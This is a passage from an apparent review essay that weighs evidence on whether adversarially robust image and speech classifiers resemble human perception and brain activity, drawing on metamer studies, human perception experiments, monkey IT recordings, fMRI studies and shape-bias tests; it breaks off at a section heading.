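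*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that training a network's gradients to follow the edges in each photograph makes it more robust, though less so than methods designed for robustness. The paper presents this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. But a photograph has the same edges whichever category the network is scoring, so matching them cannot teach the network what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The result fits better with the idea that robustness requires gradients with the structure of natural images.

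### Robust classifiers as models of images

The joint energy-based models of Chang Ortega and colleagues use one set of category scores both to classify images and to judge how probable they are. Any classifier can be read in this way. If p(x, y) is proportional to the exponential of the score f(x)[y], then

$$\nabla_x f(x)[y] = \nabla_x \log p(x|y)$$

because the remaining terms do not depend on the image. Every classifier's gradients therefore describe some distribution of images. They will look meaningful if that distribution resembles the real one, and *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) uses this approach to explain why robust classifiers can generate images.

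Recent measurements suggest that the resemblance is partial. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the energies that CIFAR-10 networks assign to images, where a lower energy means a more probable image. Attacking an image changed its energy by 10.2 on average in a standard network, 5.9 in a joint energy-based model and 1.5 in an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network therefore assigned similar energies to attacked and real photographs. But the energies of its generated images overlapped with those of real photographs far less than in the joint energy-based models.

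Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that attacks with no target category produce images with lower energy than the original photographs. A good model of natural images should not rate an attacked photograph as more natural than a real one. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), from the same group, reports a trade-off between quality and variety in the images robust classifiers generate. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, got a single network to classify robustly and generate well, but they did so by adding a second form of adversarial training that trains it to distinguish real images from generated ones.

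### What gradients reveal about categories

Like inversions, images made by following gradients do not show where a network changes its answer. Following either of two networks' gradients may add a dog's features to a photograph of a cat, but one network may change its answer a fifth of the way to the dog and the other three fifths. Large attacks cover the whole path, but researchers usually look only at the final image. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested often disagreed with one another, even though robust training of this kind normally produces meaningful gradients.

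The starting image also matters. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradients of 18 CIFAR-10 networks until each network assigned the image to a category with at least 90% confidence. The resulting images usually still looked like noise. A network with 43% accuracy under AutoAttack produced no recognisable images, and one with 71% accuracy produced them only for horses, dogs and deer. By one estimate, real photographs of a category vary in about 10 independent directions, while the images that the most robust networks confidently assign to it vary in about 250. For a standard network, the estimate was about 3,060 directions out of 3,072.

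So robust training rules out many meaningless images, but the networks still accept far more of them than people would. The test is harsh, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, and the search looked for images that produced higher confidence than most real ones do. Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable images far more often, perhaps partly because they started from blurry seeds that already had the colours and rough layout of the category.

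Defenders of the human-like view can reply that knowing what natural images look like is part of seeing as people do. Yin and colleagues write that "a model that truly understands should be able to both recognize and imagine". By Bayes' theorem, a network that modeled exactly how probable each image was in each category would also be the best possible classifier of real photographs. On this view, the manifold explanation is compatible with the human-like one because it describes something networks and people have in common.

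Chang Ortega and colleagues provide some support for this, though their networks had no adversarial training. Maps of the image regions that influenced a purely discriminative network were diffuse, while those for a network with some generative training concentrated on parts of the object that people had clicked on. The researchers also let networks adjust images with conflicting shape and texture, using the same kind of noisy gradient steps as in training. This increased shape bias in networks with enough generative training and had almost no effect on the purely discriminative one.

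The reply works best for ordinary photographs. Srinivas and colleagues note that the best possible classifier is defined only on the surface of natural images, because no category has examples anywhere else. A picture halfway between a lion and a race car is off this surface, so even perfect knowledge of real photographs would not determine its category. But people largely agreed on how to classify such blends in Reznik and colleagues' experiment, so their category boundaries must depend on more than the distribution of photographs.

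## Whether images made with robust models work on people

Most of the evidence from inversions and gradients rests on researchers' own impressions of the images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that researchers could see the largest effects by informal inspection but could not reliably predict experimental results from it. Some controlled experiments test whether people recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph, and others test whether changes that alter a network's answer also alter a person's.

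### Metamers made layer by layer

Feather and colleagues made model metamers for one layer of a network at a time, taking 24,000 steps of gradient descent from random noise. If A stands for a photograph's activations in that layer and A′ for its metamer's, they minimised

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Each layer in these networks depends only on the layers before it, so a match in one layer carries over to all later layers, including the category scores, while earlier layers can still differ. Making metamers for each layer in turn shows where a network discards information that people need. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same category as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs.

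The image task used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. In the speech task, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle of it, choosing from 793 possible words.

With all ten standard image networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and did little better than chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers. Many of these looked like noise, and metamers from the late layers of two speech networks sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely more on shape by using images with altered textures. Five of the ten standard networks were trained on larger datasets. More data had helped networks with sketches and distorted photographs, but it did not prevent this failure.

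Feather and colleagues found that for every image network they tried it on, adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth also helped, but less than adversarial training. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of robust networks less often than photographs. Participants chose from only 16 options, which made the task easier than naming the objects freely would have been.

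In the speech networks, perturbing a cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear, helped more than perturbing the raw sound wave. Engstrom and colleagues had proposed that designers choose which changes a network should ignore, and this result suggests that changes to a representation closer to human hearing are a better choice.

Robustness alone does not guarantee recognisable metamers. A robust network gives the same category to images that people cannot tell apart, whereas the metamer test measures whether people give the same category to images that the network cannot tell apart. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099), although a sample this small could miss a modest one. They also compared two about equally robust variants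 of the AlexNet classifier. One reduced aliasing, the distortion that comes from shrinking an image without blurring it first, and the other had a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the reduced-aliasing network much more often.

### Metamers shown to other networks

Feather and colleagues then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 layers of various image networks, people's success at recognising a layer's metamers correlated closely with the average success of other networks.

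This suggests that much of the problem comes from differences that only one network ignores, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. The gain in recognisability is weaker evidence of human-like vision than it first appears, because a network could become easier for people to interpret by losing its quirks, without acquiring anything specific to human vision. People may have quirks of their own, as Reznik and colleagues also noted. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system need not have them to this degree.

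If the quirks of individual networks make these images hard to recognise, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting an image. Groups of convolutional networks, both standard and robust, produced late-layer metamers that looked natural and that networks could recognise. Groups of robust transformers also produced natural-looking images, but these scored low on recognisability. However, the scores came from networks and image-quality formulas, not from people.

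### How the method of generating images changes the answer

Engstrom and colleagues had found that inversions of robust networks resembled the target image, while Feather and colleagues still found many that people could not name. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, examined why studies of this kind disagree. They generated images by minimising

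$$\frac{\|g(x_t) - g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where g gives the network's representation, x_t is the target image and x is the image being adjusted. The optional term R adds a preference about what the result should look like. Some earlier researchers had used it to favour smooth, natural-looking images, and others had left it out.

Without R, the surveys strongly favoured robust networks. Participants saw a generated image and chose which looked more like it, the target or the random noise the search had started from. They chose the target 99.5% of the time for a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 5.3% of the time for a standard one. This test is easy, because a faint trace of the target is enough for people to choose it over noise. In a harder task, people matched each generated image to one of three similar photographs and were right 97.1% of the time for the robust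 network, against 33% for guessing. Robust networks evidently keep enough detail for people to match an image to its source, but people may need more to name an object after a brief glimpse.

To compare more networks and more versions of R, Nanda and colleagues replaced the participants with LPIPS, a similarity score based on another network's activations. They also tried an R that favors images that look unlike the target according to LPIPS. The table gives the share of generated images that were closer to the target than to the noise, as measured by LPIPS.

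| Network | No preference | Preference for natural-looking images | Preference for images unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, robust | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, robust | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |

A preference for natural-looking images can hide a network's failures, so the version without R gives the fairest comparison of networks. The last column suggests that even robust networks can match the target to images very unlike it, if someone searches for them. But LPIPS both guided that search and scored its results, and no participants rated those images. LPIPS also gave much lower scores than people did, with only 53.6% for the robust ResNet-50 in the direct comparison, although it ranked networks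 in roughly the same order.

Architecture also mattered. As with the two AlexNets, similarly robust models gave very different results. The robust ResNet-18 and VGG-16 were 50.9% and 48.4% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, but people chose the target for 96.0% of the ResNet's images and only 38.8% of the VGG's.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Metamers show which image changes a network ignores. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead tested whether changes that strongly affect a network also affect people. They used PGD on ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories.

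The largest image change allowed in their main comparisons was an ℓ2 distance of 30, which is about 20 levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. They estimated that random noise of this size doesn't change people's answers. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

| Source of the change, at a budget of 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Robust network, pushing away from the original category | About 90% no longer reported the original category |
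| Robust network, pushing towards a chosen category | About 60% reported the chosen category (chance is 11%) |
| Standard network, either kind of push | Little or no effect |
| Blending in a real photograph of the chosen category | No increase in reports of the chosen category |

The robust network in the table had a training budget of 3, so these changes were ten times larger than those it was trained to resist. Networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10 were both less effective at changing people's answers, so more robust training did not always help. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers matched the chosen category, and on random noise, where 70% did. For some categories, though, the images made from noise were unconvincing.

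Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as "wormholes" between human percepts. Their results do not show that people are as easily fooled as standard networks, because a budget of 30 can be enough to change what a picture really shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of only 19. Many participants may simply have reported what they saw. The comparison with blending is more informative, because a blended image with the same budget contains a little of everything in the second photograph, whereas the robust network's gradients concentrated the change on details that people use to recognise the category.

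In the same experiment, the researchers also showed the altered images to a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start, to make the comparison with people fair. People's answers largely changed in the same direction as this network's, but the perturbations typically had to be about twice as large before people's answers changed as often. Part of this gap is expected, because the perturbations were designed for a network of the same type.

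### Adversarial images made with standard networks

Adversarial images made with standard networks have some influence on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reported this for brief viewing in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues extended the finding to smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing time in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

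In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw images altered by up to 32 levels per pixel value, and chose between the true category and the one the attack had targeted. They made more mistakes (95% confidence interval 4 to 9 percentage points) than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down before being added to the photograph. But a perturbation this large might have caused mistakes just by hiding important parts of the object.

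A later experiment avoided that problem. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each altered towards a different wrong category, and chose which looked more like a given category. For example, they might choose which copy of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. When the researchers altered pixel values by at most 2 levels, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the images chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable with 389 participants, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. People's choices also depended on which category they had to look for, so they were not just picking the more distorted copy.

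This result is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that standard networks' perturbations barely affect what people report. People comparing two nearly identical images of an omelette can show a slight bias that would never make them call the omelette a cat. The result also means that networks can share some sensitivities with people without adversarial training. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to complex statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks. Perturbations that followed edges influenced people more, which fits this explanation.

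Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) concluded that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to images designed to fool them. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants had apparently guessed from superficial features such as colour. Gaziv and colleagues' much larger effects are harder to explain this way, because their participants chose among nine categories and blended images did not have the same effect.

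### Teaching people new categories

If a robust model's gradients point to details that people use, following them might also make objects easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered images to raise the score that a robust ResNet-50 gave the correct category. People who saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds identified 75% of the originals and up to 84% of the enhanced versions. Three ordinary methods of adjusting contrast or lighting had no significant effect, even though they changed the pixels more. The robust network's score for the correct category also helped predict which unaltered photographs people would get wrong.

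Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to identify four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or two types of colon tissue. Each person practised on 128 images with feedback and took a test on 40 new, unaltered ones. One group began practice with easy, enhanced images. The enhancement halved after every 16 images and then stopped, while the images became harder. Other groups received only part of this treatment.

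| Practice images | Moth test | Skin lesion test |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Easy at first, unaltered | 49% | 44% |
| The same easier selection in shuffled order, unaltered | 58% | 45% |
| Easy and enhanced at first (the full method) | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% on both tests. The full method also improved results on colon tissue and shortened practice by 20% to 23%. Its accuracy was not significantly better than with fading enhancement alone or with the shuffled selection of easier images, so much of the benefit might come from choosing easier images.

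The group with enhancement alone provides the clearest evidence about shared features. These people practised on images altered to suit the network and then did better on unaltered images. The enhanced details, such as the spots the network had enlarged on one moth's wings, must therefore have been useful to them in real photographs. No group learned from images enhanced by a standard network, so the teaching experiment itself cannot show how much the robust training contributed. The method can also make a category look too uniform. With strong enhancement, pictures of harmless moles all turned into similar smooth blobs, which could mislead a medical student about how varied real moles are.

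### Straighter paths through video

Another proposed resemblance concerns how a representation changes over time. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, tested networks for a property that earlier experiments had found in human vision. A first version of the study appeared in 2022. They did not show images to people. For each frame of a video, x_t is the list of pixel values or of activations in some layer, and the curvature at that frame is the angle between one change and the next:

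$$v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

When a white dot moves one pixel to the right in each frame of a video, each step switches one pixel off and the next one on, and the angle between successive changes in pixel values is 120 degrees. A representation that recorded only the dot's position would change in the same direction each time, so the angle would be zero and the path would be straight. Human perception follows a straighter path through natural videos than the pixel values do.

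Standard image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier had a straighter path than its standard counterpart, and most were straighter than the pixels, although these networks were trained only on still images. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not show this straightening. A network with a front end modelled on the visual cortex also lacked it, despite its reported resistance to attacks. Harrington and colleagues therefore attributed the effect to adversarial training rather than to robustness itself. Feather and colleagues drew the same conclusion about metamers.

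The effect also depended on the task. Robust networks trained to outline objects, whose output has to change as things move, still made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Straightness is a similarity between robust classifiers and people, but it describes only the shape of a path, so two systems could both represent a video as a straight path and still identify different things in it.

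### Shared sensitivity and full agreement

An image that changes both a network's answer and a person's shows that the two share a sensitivity, but not that they share all their sensitivities. The search for such images considers only changes that affect the network, so the test leaves out anything that matters to people but not to the network.

A simplified example shows how much this can leave out. In it, both the network and a person respond linearly to small changes in an image, with the same overall sensitivity but different preferred directions, separated by an angle θ. A change along the network's direction affects the person cos θ times as much as it affects the network. If cos θ is 0.5, the person needs a change twice as large for the same effect, which is similar to the gap that Gaziv and colleagues measured. A cosine of 0.5 would be far more agreement than chance, since two random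 directions among images with 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. But 1 − cos²θ, or 75%, of the person's squared sensitivity would still lie in directions to which the network did not respond at all. Human vision is not linear, so these figures are only an illustration.

Metamers can expose what this kind of search misses, because they vary whatever the network ignores. People still cannot recognise some late-layer metamers of robust networks, which shows that these networks discard some information that people rely on. But passing the metamer test proves little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamers would be the original images, yet it would recognise nothing. Researchers can also start with image changes that matter to people and test whether the network responds to them, as Tramèr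 and colleagues did with their hand-altered digits.

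## Whether robust models match recordings from the brain

Brain recordings let researchers compare networks with biological vision without relying on what people report. The results conflict. Images designed with robust networks control neurons much better than those designed with standard networks. But robust networks are no closer than standard ones to matching how monkeys' neurons separate categories.

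### Predicting responses to ordinary images and sounds

Most comparisons use an encoding model, a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the activations in one layer of a network. Adversarial training sometimes improves these predictions slightly. In *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) submitted four versions of one vision transformer to Brain-Score, which rates each match from 0 to 1.

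| Training | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 83.1% |
| Rotated images | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 | 79.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 | 64.6% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 73.5% |

Adversarial training raised the scores for all four brain areas, but it lowered the behavioural score unless the network also trained on rotated images. There was only one network per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

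Other comparisons found no gain, including several that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made encoding models of human fMRI responses more robust but less accurate. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found that standard and robust networks predicted activity with similar accuracy in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

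Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, found one reason for such ties. When two models predict nearly the same responses, recordings cannot show which is better. They compared a standard and a robust speech network using brain recordings from 30 people listening to natural sounds. The predictions of the two encoding models were almost as similar as those of a single model fitted twice to different sounds.

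### Steering neurons in monkeys

Researchers can distinguish between such models by using each one to design images that should increase or decrease a neuron's firing, then testing whether they do. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did this with a robust network and three macaques.

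The researchers recorded from about ten sites at a time in IT, the highest stage of the visual pathway. On the first day, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an encoding model based on a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and used PGD to alter new photographs. They designed each alteration to shift the sites' combined activity in a chosen direction, for example by raising one site's activity while leaving the others unchanged. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

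The effects are in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. A range of 4σ covers about 95% of those responses. The altered photographs typically moved activity by 2.7σ in the chosen direction, which was 2.6 times the average unintended change. At one site, the original photographs produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, while the altered ones averaged 514.

The model predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. Errors in fitting the regression may explain some of the gap, because the effects also fell well short of predictions in a simulation that used the network's own units in place of neurons. All the altered photographs came from a robust network, so the experiment cannot show how much robust training contributed.

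In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face patches, regions of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. For each recording site, they used responses to 800 photographs to fit one encoding model based on a standard ResNet-50 and another based on a robust one. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

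Prince and colleagues then altered ten photographs in 11 steps, from images that should suppress a site's activity to images that should increase it. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual firing, averaged over five sites, was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, it was 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur. They also made controversial images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

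Five sites per monkey, all in face patches, are a narrow basis for a general claim, but the same research group found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques, with images from ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons most consistently. Reznik and colleagues argue that robust networks' categories are not human-like, but they accept the group's full study, published in August 2026, as evidence that robust networks control neurons better.

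### How robust the neurons are

Alterations that Gaziv and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible pushed some IT sites beyond their normal range, so neurons in a robust visual system can be quite sensitive to small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, had already attacked IT neurons in macaques directly and found them about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. Their paper's running header is a stronger claim, "Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons".

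Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of IT activity may produce the same percept. If so, people's stable perception depends partly on how later brain areas read IT, and a network could match the neurons' responses without sharing that stability.

This complicates the interpretation of McNeal and Ratan Murty's results. They tested how far a small perturbation could move an encoding model's prediction for a voxel:

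$$s_i = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i(x+\delta) - r_i(x)|$$

Here r_i(x) is the predicted response of voxel i to image x. The study compared 14 standard networks with several robust ResNet-50s, using brain recordings from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs. An attack with a perturbation budget of 5 could push a standard model's prediction outside the normal range of responses. A pilot experiment suggested that perturbations of this size were too small for people to notice. The robust models' predictions were much more stable. Perturbations made with one robust model also affected other robust models, while those made with standard models rarely transferred.

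McNeal and Ratan Murty take this stability as a sign that robust models are more brain-like. But they did not scan anyone viewing the altered images, so they could not tell how much the voxels' real responses would change. The monkey experiments suggest that real responses sometimes change more than slightly, although a voxel pools the activity of many neurons and may be more stable than any of them. Larger perturbations give their hypothesis more specific support. When they used a robust model to raise the predicted response of the face area, images became more face-like. This fits what neuroscientists know about the area, but they did not measure the brain's response to these images.

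### Controversial sounds and the auditory cortex

Skrill and colleagues did collect new recordings. To separate the two speech networks, they synthesised sounds that minimised

$$L(S) = \sum_i \Big( \big[\mathrm{cov}(E_i^{S}, E_i^{AR})\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{m}\big[\mathrm{var}(E_i^{m}) - V_i^*\big]^2 \Big)$$

Here E_i^S and E_i^AR are the standard and adversarially robust models' predictions for voxel i, and m stands for either model. The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The second makes each set vary widely from sound to sound, so that the responses stand out from measurement noise. The target variance V* was five times that of natural sounds. The resulting stimuli included speech-like sounds, modulated noise and dense clouds of tones.

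Six new people then listened to natural and synthesised sounds in a scanner. The two models were about equally accurate on natural sounds. On synthesised sounds, the robust model did slightly better than on natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero across almost the whole auditory cortex. In the fuller report, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found an advantage for the robust model in every region they tested.

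The method did not force this result. If two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the true response cannot add up to more than 1. If the robust model's correlation were 0.7, the standard model's could still reach 0.71. The loss also treats the two models symmetrically. The result is strong evidence that adversarial training improved this speech network as a model of the auditory cortex, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks with the same design.

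### Decision variable correlation

Qian and colleagues compared how monkeys' brains and neural networks separate pairs of categories, such as cars and planes. They used existing recordings from two macaques that had passively viewed 3,200 images, 400 from each of eight categories such as animals, cars and faces. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey, from V4 and IT combined.

1. Reduce each representation to 25 numbers per image, because the next step is unreliable when a representation has many more dimensions than there are images.
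2. Find the direction that best separates cars from planes, independently for each monkey or network.
3. Measure where each image falls along that direction. This is its decision variable. A car near the midpoint is one that the representation barely distinguishes from a plane.
4. Within each category, correlate the two observers' decision variables across images. A high correlation means that the cars that look most like planes to one observer also look most like planes to the other.
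5. Correct for noise, and average the results over all categories and pairs.

Step 4 matters because two accurate observers would correlate strongly across both categories just by telling cars from planes. For the noise correction, Qian and colleagues split each monkey's neurons, or each network's units, into two halves and repeated the analysis on each half. They then calculated

$$\rho_{corrected} = \frac{r_{cross}}{r_{self}}$$

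where r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between one observer's halves and the other's, and r_self is the geometric mean of the correlations between each observer's own two halves. If r_cross is 0.40, one observer's halves correlate at 0.8 and the other's at 0.6, then r_self is about 0.69 and the corrected value is 0.58.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
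| 43 standard ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The robust networks had become much more like one another without becoming more like the monkeys. Robust classifiers agreed little in Reznik and colleagues' experiment, but the two results are compatible because that experiment used images chosen to make such classifiers disagree.

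Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the robust networks' result. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). Robust networks are usually less accurate, so under the same trend they would have matched the monkeys better than the standard networks did.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from two monkeys and a small sample of neurons, and the robust networks were not paired with standard networks of the same design. The monkeys were not sorting the pictures into categories, so the direction the method finds to separate the categories in their neural activity may not be the one a monkey would use to choose between them.

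### Why the measures disagree

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how an encoding model can predict neurons well but control them badly. Its predictions depend on the weighted sum w·x, where x holds the features of a natural image and w the model's weights, while control requires changing the image along w itself. Natural images vary much less in fine detail than in coarse patterns, so a large error in the weights for fine detail barely affects predictions.

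For example, suppose a neuron responds only to coarse patterns. An encoding model correctly gives these a weight of 1 but mistakenly gives fine detail a weight of 5. If natural images vary by 1 unit in coarse patterns and 0.01 in fine detail, the mistake typically shifts a prediction by 0.05, and the predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.99. But an image change of length 1 along the model's weights consists mostly of fine detail, so it raises the predicted response by 5.1 and the actual response by only 0.2.

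The theory also explains the group's finding that some models that control neurons poorly can still predict which of another model's images will work. In the example, the faulty model would correctly predict the effect of changing only the coarse patterns. Srinivas and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces sensitivity to unnatural changes, so it should leave the regression with fewer misleading features. The robust networks' advantage in steering neurons may therefore come partly from being less sensitive to unnatural changes, and not only from features they share with the brain.

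Decision variable correlation can be low even when a network can be used to predict and control neurons, because the measure never fits the network to the neurons. Suppose a set of neurons separates cars from planes by outline alone. A network represents outline equally well but also uses colour, which is unrelated to outline within each category, and its decision variable is 0.28 × outline + 0.96 × colour. A regression can pick out the outline feature, so it can predict the neurons perfectly and be used to steer them. But the decision variables correlate at only 0.28, because the network mostly uses colour to separate the categories.

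All three kinds of result can therefore be correct. Robust networks seem to contain features that are better for controlling neurons, but may combine these with other features when separating categories. This would fit Reznik and colleagues' view that partial correspondence with the brain can coexist with different category boundaries. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in their images, neurons and networks. Researchers could test it by measuring control and decision variable correlation in the same neurons, using matched standard and robust networks.

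### Whether brain-like networks are more robust

If robustness and similarity to the brain have a common cause, networks that resemble the brain should be harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues tested this with 118 models and 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They ran AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, well below the usual 4/255, so that standard models would not all fail completely.

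Models' average benchmark scores only weakly predicted their robustness. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and the average behavioural score at most 7%. The average engineering score, which measures performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Three of the best use cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture disagree. Hoak and colleagues describe these benchmarks as scoring how often a model classifies an image by its shape, so the positive correlation means that more robust models chose shape more often. Yet they group the benchmarks with measures of texture bias and conclude that robustness goes with a preference for texture over shape. Two other strong predictors involve texture, but they measure how well a model predicts V1 and V2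 responses to texture images, not whether it prefers texture when naming objects.

A more direct test is to make a network more brain-like and see whether it becomes more robust. Dapello and colleagues first tried this in 2020 with VOneNets and reported greater resistance to attacks. Hoak and colleagues dropped these V1-like networks because of altered or masked gradients, so the reported gain may be too high.

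Dapello and colleagues later trained networks to match recordings from macaque IT. According to Qian and colleagues, the networks became more robust and their behaviour became more like people's. Other researchers have reported greater robustness after training networks on recordings from mice and from people. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, which examines the role of coarse and fine image detail in such networks, notes that the reason for the gain in robustness is still poorly understood.

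Guo and colleagues' findings suggest a limit to this approach. If IT neurons are only about as robust as units in adversarially trained networks, copying the neurons' responses could make a standard network more robust, but probably not much more robust than adversarial training would. Any further robustness in human or monkey vision would have to come from how the rest of the brain uses those responses.

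## Whether robust networks rely on shape and coarse detail as people do

People name objects mainly by their shape, while standard image classifiers rely heavily on surface texture. Adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, which seems to bring them closer to human vision. But a network could also come to prefer shape simply by ignoring fine detail, because texture depends largely on fine detail and shape on coarse detail.

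### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflict, to test which cue a viewer relies on. One shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 recognised the original photograph as a tabby cat but labelled the altered one "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, whereas people still see a cat.

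The researchers made 1,280 images in this way, using a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another. Viewers chose from 16 everyday categories, and the instructions to participants favoured neither cue. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{shape}}{n_{shape} + n_{texture}}$$

Suppose a network judges 1,200 images. It gives the shape's category for 200 of them, the texture's category for 600, and some other category for 400. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the 400 other answers are excluded. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four standard networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

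### Shape bias after adversarial training

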